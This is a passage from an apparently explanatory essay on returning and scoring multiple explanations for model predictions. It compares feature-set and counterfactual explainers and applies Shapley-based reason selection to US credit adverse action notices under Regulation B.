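| Search | Data | Sets per input |
|---|---|---|
| SIS, no shared features | beer reviews | one or two for most |
| SIS, no shared features | DNA sequences | usually one |
| Patch search, no shared patches | images | about 2 |
| Patch search, up to one shared patch | images | about 5 |

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) introduces MULTEX, a method that consistently finds more explanations than the patch search. It also criticises the patch search for returning sets that don't always support the model's top label, which would be a failure of validity. Neither the table nor this comparison shows how often a method returns at least two explanations that pass all four tests, which is what a user would most like to know. The counts cover sufficiency, and the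 ladybug example suggests that some of these sets would fail when other pixels return.

The number of explanations also depends on the threshold. For the earlier review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", SIS returns only {very, good} at τ = 0.9, but at τ = 0.7 it also returns {nice}. The model and the review are the same in both cases, so a yield is hard to interpret without its threshold.

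Attributions are a poor source of even one such set. Carter and colleagues took the top-ranked words from LIME and two other methods, keeping as many as SIS had needed. These words often fell far short of the threshold. When the researchers added words until the explanations reached the threshold, the median explanation took up 7.2% of the review for LIME, compared with 3.9% for SIS.

### Several counterfactuals

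Counterfactual methods can return several answers more easily, because two counterfactuals can change the same feature in different ways. DiCE, which appeared in the tests of top-ranked features, searches for a set of counterfactuals that are close to the input and far from each other.

Most other software returns one. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025), in *counterfactuals*, reviewed the implementations and built a package in which three methods can all return several:

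- **MOC** breeds a population of candidates and scores each one on validity, closeness to the input, number of features changed and how realistic it is. It returns every candidate that no other candidate beats across the board.
- **WhatIf** returns the most similar real cases that got the desired outcome. The original method returned one, and the package extends it to any number.
- **NICE** takes a similar case with a different outcome and copies its values into the input one feature at a time until the decision flips. The package extends this method too.

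None of these methods guarantees a minimal set of changes. A real case from WhatIf can differ from the input in nearly every feature, even if two of the differences may be enough to flip the decision. NICE can keep an early change that later ones made unnecessary. This is easy to fix afterwards by resetting each changed feature to its original value and checking whether the decision still flips, which takes one run per changed feature. Two counterfactuals that looked different may be the same after this clean-up.

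### Enumerating every explanation

Logic-based methods can return all the minimal sets. They rely on the duality between sufficient and flipping sets, and alternate between the two:

1. Ask a solver for a set of features that shares a member with every flipping set found so far and doesn't contain any sufficient set found so far.
2. If the set is sufficient, shrink it until it is minimal and record it. If it isn't, the features outside it form a flipping set, so shrink and record that.
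3. Repeat until no candidate is left.

Suppose each word in "Tastes good, refreshing" can only be present or blank. The solver may begin with the empty set, which isn't sufficient, so all three words form a flipping set that shrinks to {Tastes}. The next candidate, {Tastes}, isn't sufficient either, which gives the flipping set {good, refreshing}. The remaining two candidates, {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing}, are both sufficient. The list is complete after four rounds and includes the explanation that SIS missed.

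The method also rules out the artefact in the other review. Under the logic-based definition, "Tastes" and the second "amazing" aren't sufficient together because they fail when "smell" is present, so no extra check is needed.

Listing every explanation can take a lot of computation, because every round needs a formal check of the model and the number of rounds can grow exponentially. The MULTEX paper proves that its exponential upper bound on the number of explanations is tight, so the problem isn't just a weakness of current solvers. A complete list can also be too long to read, as it was for some of Ignatiev and colleagues' predictions, and many of its sets would share most of their features.

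### Asking a language model for reasons

A language model can write as many reasons for its answer as the user requests, so the number it gives is not evidence of how many reasons there were. If a user asks for two reasons for the score of the review "Tastes good, refreshing", the model might reply that the review mentions taste and that it contains the word "good". These are two parts of one explanation, and neither is sufficient alone.

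The same tests apply if each reason points to particular parts of the input. An evaluator can keep or remove those parts and run the model again without asking for reasons. Reasons that point to nothing in the input are harder to test, but contradictions between them are a bad sign. Camburu's thesis describes a search for inputs that make a network contradict itself when it writes explanations for its own predictions. The search found a significant number of contradictions, such as "There is a dog in the image" and "There is no dog in ..." about the same picture. That network is far smaller than current language models, so the result is weak evidence of how often they contradict themselves.

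### What the explainers can return

| Explainer | Output for one prediction | More than one explanation? | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, SHAP | one ranking | no, top-k sets are nested | validity and minimality of the chosen k |
| L2X, INVASE | one subset | no | validity, minimality, artefacts |
| Anchors | one rule | not normally | precision on relevant data, minimality |
| SIS | sufficient sets with no shared features | yes, if they don't overlap | artefacts, effects of tie-breaks |
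| Patch search, MULTEX | sets of patches or pixels | yes | artefacts, and for the patch search, support for the top label |
| DiCE, MOC | a set of counterfactuals | yes | minimality, realism |
| Logic-based enumeration | every minimal set | yes, all of them | overlap, realism of the inputs covered |

Explainers that score interactions don't fit easily into this table. A negative score for "good" and "refreshing" shows that the two words are redundant, but a reader would still have to work out the sufficient sets from the scores.

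### Scoring a collection

Evaluating a collection of explanations requires scoring each one, scoring their overlap, and testing what happens when features from several of them are removed together.

Each explanation in the collection is scored with the usual measure: the sufficiency gap for a set of features presented as sufficient, or whether the decision flips for a counterfactual. Reporting the worst explanation's score is better than reporting the average, because someone who acts on the third suggestion gains nothing from the quality of the first two.

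For overlap, a simple choice is the Jaccard distance, which Maratea and Lugubre, in *BoXoR-C*, use to compare the features behind different counterfactuals:

distance(A, B) = 1 − (number of features in both) / (number of features in either).

The distance between two sets is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing} share one of three distinct words, so their distance is 2/3. A high distance doesn't guarantee that the content is different. Two explanations that name near-duplicate measures of income have a distance of 1, although an applicant would see them as the same explanation.

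Single-explanation scores don't measure the effect of removing explanations together. SIS guarantees that removing all its sets together takes the score below the threshold, but this is a weak test when explanations share a feature. On the first beer review, the collection containing only {Tastes, good} passes even though it is missing an explanation, because removing "Tastes" alone brings the score to 0.

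Removing only the features that the explanations don't share is more informative.

| Words removed | Score left |
|---|---|
| "good" | 0.6 |
| "refreshing" | 0.6 |
| "good" and "refreshing" | 0 |

The first two rows show that each explanation still works when the other has lost its distinctive word. The third shows that no other word can replace these two. If the score had stayed at 0.6, another word would have had the same effect, and the collection would have been incomplete.

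Sets with no shared features support a stronger conclusion. If there are four such sets, each sufficient, and adding features never undoes the decision, then flipping it by removal takes at least four removals, because every set must lose a feature. For counterfactuals, the matching test is to make two suggested changes at once, because the changes can cancel each other out.

### Who gets into the comparison

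Scoring only the second explanations that an explainer returns leaves out the inputs where it returned none, which can distort a comparison. Suppose two explainers process the same 100 reviews. The first returns a second explanation for 20 reviews, and all 20 are usable. The second returns one for 80, and 60 are usable. The first explainer scores 100% on returned explanations and the second 75%, but across all 100 reviews they score 20% and 60%. An explainer can therefore raise its score on returned explanations by returning none for hard inputs.

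Comparing the two explainers only on reviews where both return a second explanation is fairer, but those reviews are not typical. They contain more redundant evidence than average and probably more words. Leave-one-out scores do especially badly on such inputs. Results from this subset might not hold for the other reviews.

The most drastic exclusion is to leave out entire explainers. If a study of joint removal admits only methods that return at least two explanations, it excludes LIME, SHAP, L2X and INVASE, so its results can't show that the remaining methods are more faithful in general. The simplest remedy is to report how many inputs each explainer was given, how many got a second explanation, and how many of those second explanations were usable. A missing second explanation should count as a failure only if the input has one. An evaluator can check this by full enumeration on small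 models, but rarely on large ones.

### The case for many explanations

Dandl and colleagues argue that a set of counterfactuals is more valuable than a single one because several may be equally good, and a set is more likely to contain one that suits the user's unstated preferences. For example, a loan applicant who can't increase their income may be able to borrow less.

Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, add an argument from stability. Suppose a model approves applicants whose value on some feature is below −1 or above 1. An applicant at 0.01 is closest to the upper threshold, and an applicant at −0.01 is closest to the lower one. If an explainer returns only the nearest counterfactual, it raises the value for one applicant and lowers it for the other, though the two are almost identical. More computing power wouldn't help, because both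 answers are correct.

Their theoretical remedy is an exhaustive explainer. Let m(x) be the distance from an input x to the nearest input with a different decision. The explainer returns every input with a different decision that lies within m(x) + ε of x, for some tolerance ε. Now take a neighbour x′ that gets the same decision as x. If c is a nearest counterfactual for x, the triangle inequality gives

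distance(x′, c) ≤ distance(x′, x) + m(x) ≤ 2 × distance(x′, x) + m(x′).

So if x′ is less than ε/2 away from x, then c is also in the list for x′. An applicant's best suggestions stay in the list for any neighbour that close. For suggestions nearer the edge of the tolerance, the guarantee holds over a smaller distance, which falls to zero at the edge.

The exhaustive list is infinite when features are continuous and can be exponentially long when they aren't, so Leofante and Potyka approximate it. They take nearby cases with a different decision and drop any that lie in a similar direction from the input to one already kept. They then move the remaining cases in a straight line towards the input, stopping just before the decision boundary.

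They compared this with DiCE on neural networks for five tabular datasets, with at most five counterfactuals per input. After a small random change to the input, the average distance between the old and new sets on the diabetes data was 0.09 for their method and 0.18 for DiCE. On the news data, the distances were 0.21 and 0.61. Their method took at most 0.3 seconds per input on these datasets, while DiCE took over a minute on the diabetes data and more than five minutes on the news data.

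The stability result is convincing, but it only measures positions in feature space, and these counterfactuals would make poor subset explanations. Moving a counterfactual towards the input along a straight line shrinks every difference without removing any, so one that starts with 20 changed features still has 20 at the end, each changed only slightly. Skipping this move made the counterfactuals on the diabetes data more varied, raising the average distance between them from 0.63 to 0.78, but left them further from the input.

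### The case against

Maratea and Lugubre (2026) see the abundance of counterfactuals as a problem because the explanations for one input often contradict each other. They argue that this leaves the cause ambiguous, weakens people's trust and makes cherry-picking possible. To address this, they cluster similar inputs and look for features that matter consistently across a cluster. They treat regions where the explanations vary a lot as unreliable.

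Some explanations that seem to contradict each other are both correct. "Earn more" and "borrow less" can both be true, since each describes what happens if everything else stays the same. "Move left" and "move right" are also both correct for the applicant at 0.01, because the model has a boundary on either side. Clustering may well find that the explanations in that region are unstable, but the model's behaviour there is definite, and a list with both suggestions describes it better than a warning would.

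A more serious objection is that someone can cherry-pick the most convenient explanation from a long list, even if every explanation on it is valid. But returning only one explanation still involves a choice. In the beer review, an arbitrary tie-break decides whether SIS reports "good" or "refreshing", and the reader never learns about the other. A full list at least lets someone else check the selection. The strongest protection is to fix a selection rule before anyone sees the explanations.

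Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, recommends a rule for choosing among counterfactuals that he and two co-authors developed in 2024. It pools the counterfactuals from several explainers and discards any that is worse than another on at least one criterion and better on none. The remaining counterfactuals are called the Pareto front. If there are still too many to read, the rule picks the one closest to an ideal point, which combines the best value found on each criterion.

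Here is a small invented example with two criteria, where low is good for both.

| Counterfactual | Features changed | Distance from input | On the Pareto front? | Distance from ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | yes | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0.37 |
| C | 4 | 0.3 | yes | 1.00 |
| D | 4 | 0.6 | no, B and C beat it | not needed |

No counterfactual reaches the ideal point, which has one changed feature and a distance of 0.3. If we rescale both criteria to run from 0 to 1 across the front, B is the closest to that point. Stefanowski reports that counterfactuals chosen this way were competitive with those from the best single methods on several datasets.

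The ideal-point step builds in a preference by giving both criteria equal weight, although he claims as an advantage that users don't have to state their preferences. An applicant who can manage only one change, for example, would want A. Stopping at the front avoids this and leaves three options, but it doesn't guarantee variety. Two counterfactuals that change income by nearly the same amount can both be on the front, while D drops out even if it is the only one that leaves income unchanged. To select a few explanations that differ from each other, the rule would need overlap as a criterion for the whole selection, since a counterfactual can only be distinct relative to others.

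## Choosing several reasons for a credit denial

When a US lender refuses credit, the law entitles the applicant to an explanation in an adverse action notice. The explanation often names several features. This requirement dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for them, publishes an official interpretation.

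### What the rules require

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the outcome. If it denies credit, it must give its reasons or explain how to request them. The statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

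Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must also accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to creditworthiness. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The lender doesn't have to give a set number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

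The rules don't specify how to decide which reasons are principal. The interpretation gives two acceptable methods and allows others that produce substantially similar results. The first is to name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just qualified. The second uses the average for all applicants.

These methods can rank the reasons differently. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points on income and 10 on credit history. If people who only just qualified average 25 on income and 20 on credit history, the first method ranks income first. If all applicants average 25 and 35, the second ranks credit history first.

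Both methods also assume that each factor earns its own points, as on a traditional scorecard. In such an additive model, if removing a factor means replacing its points with the average, the applicant's shortfall on that factor equals both its single drop (the change in score when only that factor is removed) and its Shapley value. When factors interact, they have no separate points to compare, and the examples don't show how to choose reasons in that case.

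The notice rules survived several changes to the surrounding law. Shanklin and colleagues note that in 2025 the CFPB withdrew its guidance on notices for decisions made by complex algorithms, but that this didn't affect the regulation or its official interpretation. In April 2026 the agency issued a final rule that removed liability for policies with unintended discriminatory effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises the rule, and GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives its effective date as 21 July. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over these three changes on 29 October; their lawsuit does not dispute the duty to give reasons.

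### The Wells Fargo procedure

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons, for which the bank later filed a patent application. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start with a model that predicts p, the probability that the applicant will default. The lender refuses if p is above a threshold. They work with the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because such models are usually simpler on that scale. The procedure is as follows:

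1. Choose an approved profile as the reference.
2. Group closely related features into factors that make sense as reasons.
3. Compute each factor's Shapley value, using the reference profile's values as stand-ins.
4. Name the factors with the largest values.

Shapley values computed against one fixed profile are called baseline Shapley values. Each combination of factors needs only one run of the model, so five factors need 32 runs. If the model contains an interaction term b × x1 × x2, the share for x1 is b times the difference in x1 between the applicant's profile and the fixed one, times the average of the two profiles' x2 values. Swapping x1 and x2 gives the share for x2.

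Nair and colleagues tried this on simulated data for 50,000 credit-card customers with ten features. The lender refuses anyone with a default probability above 0.25. The reference, at the 75th percentile of each feature, has a default probability of 0.016. The table shows the contributions for two refused applicants. Inquiries are lenders' requests to see a person's credit report, and utilisation is how much of their available credit a person uses.

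| Factor | Applicant 1 (p = 0.294) | Applicant 2 (p = 0.858) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Accounts past due | 0 | 4.476 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Utilisation | 0.018 | −0.018 |

If the notice gave two reasons, it would name credit history and inquiries for the first applicant, and past-due accounts and credit history for the second. Without grouping, both of the second applicant's reasons would have been about late payment, because the two largest contributions from single features were measures of late payment (1.850 and 1.712) and credit history was third at 1.565.

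Credit history is a single feature, but its contribution to the second applicant's score rose from 1.565 to 1.785 when the other features were grouped. This can happen only if credit history interacts with some of them. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) similarly notes that a group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' values.

A lender also can't tell from a large group value which reason to write. In that paper's example, a large contribution from revolving credit could mean high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002 — Sample Notification Forms* warns against reasons that are too broad. A lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

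The experiment hardly tests the difficult case, in which interacting features belong to different factors. Nair and colleagues highlight two interactions, one between two measures of utilisation and the other between two measures of debt. Grouping puts each pair in a single factor, so the procedure doesn't have to divide the pair's joint effect between two reasons.

### The choice of approved profile

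The first applicant narrowly missed approval. Lowering the log-odds by 0.22 would have been enough, but the reference profile's log-odds are 3.24 lower than the applicant's. About 93% of the difference that the procedure divides up therefore lies beyond the point of approval. The procedure could still give length of credit history as a reason for denying an applicant whose history is as long as that of people who just qualified, because the reference profile has a longer one.

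Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold. This matches the first method in the official interpretation and helps show applicants where they fell short of qualifying. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference because it accepts any approved profile. But Nair and colleagues point out that the threshold's position among the features is an estimate, and that using a different reference for each applicant could be hard to explain to customers.

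A reference at the threshold is less useful for finding a few changes that would lead to approval. If every factor counts against the applicant and the factors don't interact, the applicant reaches the threshold only after replacing all of them. To find two or three changes that would be enough, a lender has to test larger improvements.

### Four factors and room for two reasons

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which interacting features do belong to different factors. An applicant who is denied credit has a short credit history, high utilisation, a delinquency (a missed payment) and several recent inquiries. The first two together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is present, so all four features together add 9.5.

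Removing a factor here means replacing it with the approved profile's value, and the drop is the fall in log-odds.

| Factor | Single drop | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 2 |
| High utilisation | 4 | 2 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Short credit history and high utilisation are complementary, so the Shapley values split their joint effect equally.

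A two-reason notice based on the Shapley values names delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors alone would lower the log-odds by more. If the high utilisation were an error in the credit report, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. (The sample notices do tell applicants that they can get a free copy of their report and dispute errors, so some might find the mistake anyway.)

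Ranking factors by their single drops would select short credit history and high utilisation, the worst of the six possible pairs when both factors are removed.

| Factors named | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, short history | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Delinquency, high utilisation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Inquiries, short history | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Inquiries, high utilisation | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
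| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Short history, high utilisation | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose approval requires a drop of at least 6. The Shapley pair produces a drop of 5.5 and the pair with the largest single drops produces 4, so neither is enough. The other four pairs all reach 6. Because no single factor does, these four pairs are the minimal flipping sets for this decision.

The required drop of 6 is only an illustration, and the result depends on it. With a required drop of 5, the Shapley pair would be enough, but no pair would be enough above 7. Naming a third reason would also help, because short history or high utilisation comes next in the Shapley ranking, and removing all three named factors would eliminate the full 9.5. The notice could name all four factors without exceeding the number the CFPB considers helpful. When there are more factors than the notice has room for,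 though, the lender still has to choose among them.

A notice can get a high faithfulness score without naming the factors whose change would help the applicant most. Shanklin and colleagues show that the Wells Fargo procedure ranks notices of equal length exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation does. This version weights the removed groups by the Shapley formula and replaces the summed attributions with the share of the named factors in each group. In this example, delinquency and inquiries get the highest correlation, 0.69, because they have the largest Shapley contributions. Delinquency with either interacting factor gets 0.60, even though the joint drop is larger.

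### The case for dividing joint effects

The single drops in the example add up to 13.5, but the total difference is 9.5, because the 4 from the interaction counts in full for both factors. Shapley values avoid this double counting, so they are a sensible way to divide responsibility for the score.

Apportioning responsibility fits one purpose of the notice, discouraging discrimination. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* describes the notices as making lending decisions more transparent and helping to protect applicants. The theory is that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. For this purpose, the features the score was based on matter whether or not the applicant can change them.

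Suppose a model applies a penalty to anyone who has a protected characteristic or a short credit history. If an applicant has both, the protected characteristic has a single drop of 0, because removing it alone leaves the penalty in place. Its Shapley value is half the penalty, so it could appear in a notice based on Shapley values.

A protected characteristic might still be left out of the notice. If high utilisation in the four-factor example were a protected characteristic, its share of 2 would keep it out of a two-reason notice, although removing it alone would lower the log-odds by 4. Shanklin and colleagues also point out that dividing joint effects justifies the ranking only if the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares. The rules don't state this, and it isn't obvious that joint effects need to be divided for a notice that reports no amounts.

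### The case for naming consequential corrections

Notices are also meant to educate applicants and help them correct mistakes. An error in a credit report may affect just one entry, and the single drop shows how much correcting that entry would improve the score. By this standard, high utilisation belongs in the notice.

But single drops fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Suppose the penalty of 4 instead applies if the applicant has a short history *or* high utilisation. Each factor is now redundant given the other, so their single drops fall to 0, while the Shapley values stay at 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. The table shows the joint drop from removing the factors that each method would name.

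| Reasons | How the lender chooses | Penalty needs both factors | Penalty needs either factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | largest Shapley values | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | largest single drops | 4 | 5.5 |
| 2 | largest joint drop | 7 | 5.5 |
| 3 | largest Shapley values | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | largest single drops | 7 | 5.5 |
| 3 | largest joint drop | 9.5 | 7 |

In the either-factor version, no pair of changes reaches the required 6. Adding a third reason isn't enough for either ranking, because the top three reasons in both are delinquency, inquiries and only one of the two factors behind the penalty. To succeed with three changes, the applicant has to correct both of those factors, plus either delinquency or inquiries.

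Shanklin and colleagues use this kind of penalty to qualify their objection to Shapley values. Wanting to help applicants correct consequential problems is a reason to question the ranking, but it doesn't mean lenders should rank factors by their single drops instead.

### The case for choosing the set together

An applicant who wants to qualify next time needs changes that work in combination. The lender can look for them by comparing how much the model's output drops when different groups of factors are removed together, or by searching for the smallest group whose removal flips the decision. With a handful of factors, this takes almost no extra computation, because the exact Shapley calculation has already run the model on every combination.

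The main legal difficulty is that lenders may not leave out a principal reason. In the original example, delinquency with short history and delinquency with high utilisation both have a joint drop of 7. The lender would have to pick one pair, but short history and high utilisation play identical roles, so it is hard to see how only one of them could be a principal reason. Requiring only that the set flips the decision gives the lender even more discretion. A notice naming inquiries and high utilisation would qualify, although it omits delinquency, which has the largest Shapley value.

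A large joint drop may also depend on changes that the applicant can't make. Someone may be able to pay down a card balance within months, but can't quickly acquire a long credit history or erase an accurate record of missed payments. Nair and colleagues suggest choosing a reference that differs from the applicant only in features the person can change more easily. This makes sense for advice but would work poorly for exposing discrimination, since it could exclude the characteristics that a lender must not use.

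A lender could also treat the interacting factors as one reason, such as "short credit history and high utilisation". The combined factor has a Shapley value of 4 in both versions of the example, so it ranks first, with delinquency second. Removing all the features in these two reasons lowers the log-odds by 7 in both versions. The lender could write the combined reason on the sample form's line for "other" reasons, and naming both features is more specific than using a broad group label. But the applicant still wouldn't know whether they need to improve one of the two or both. The lender could explain this in one more sentence, though the rules don't require it.
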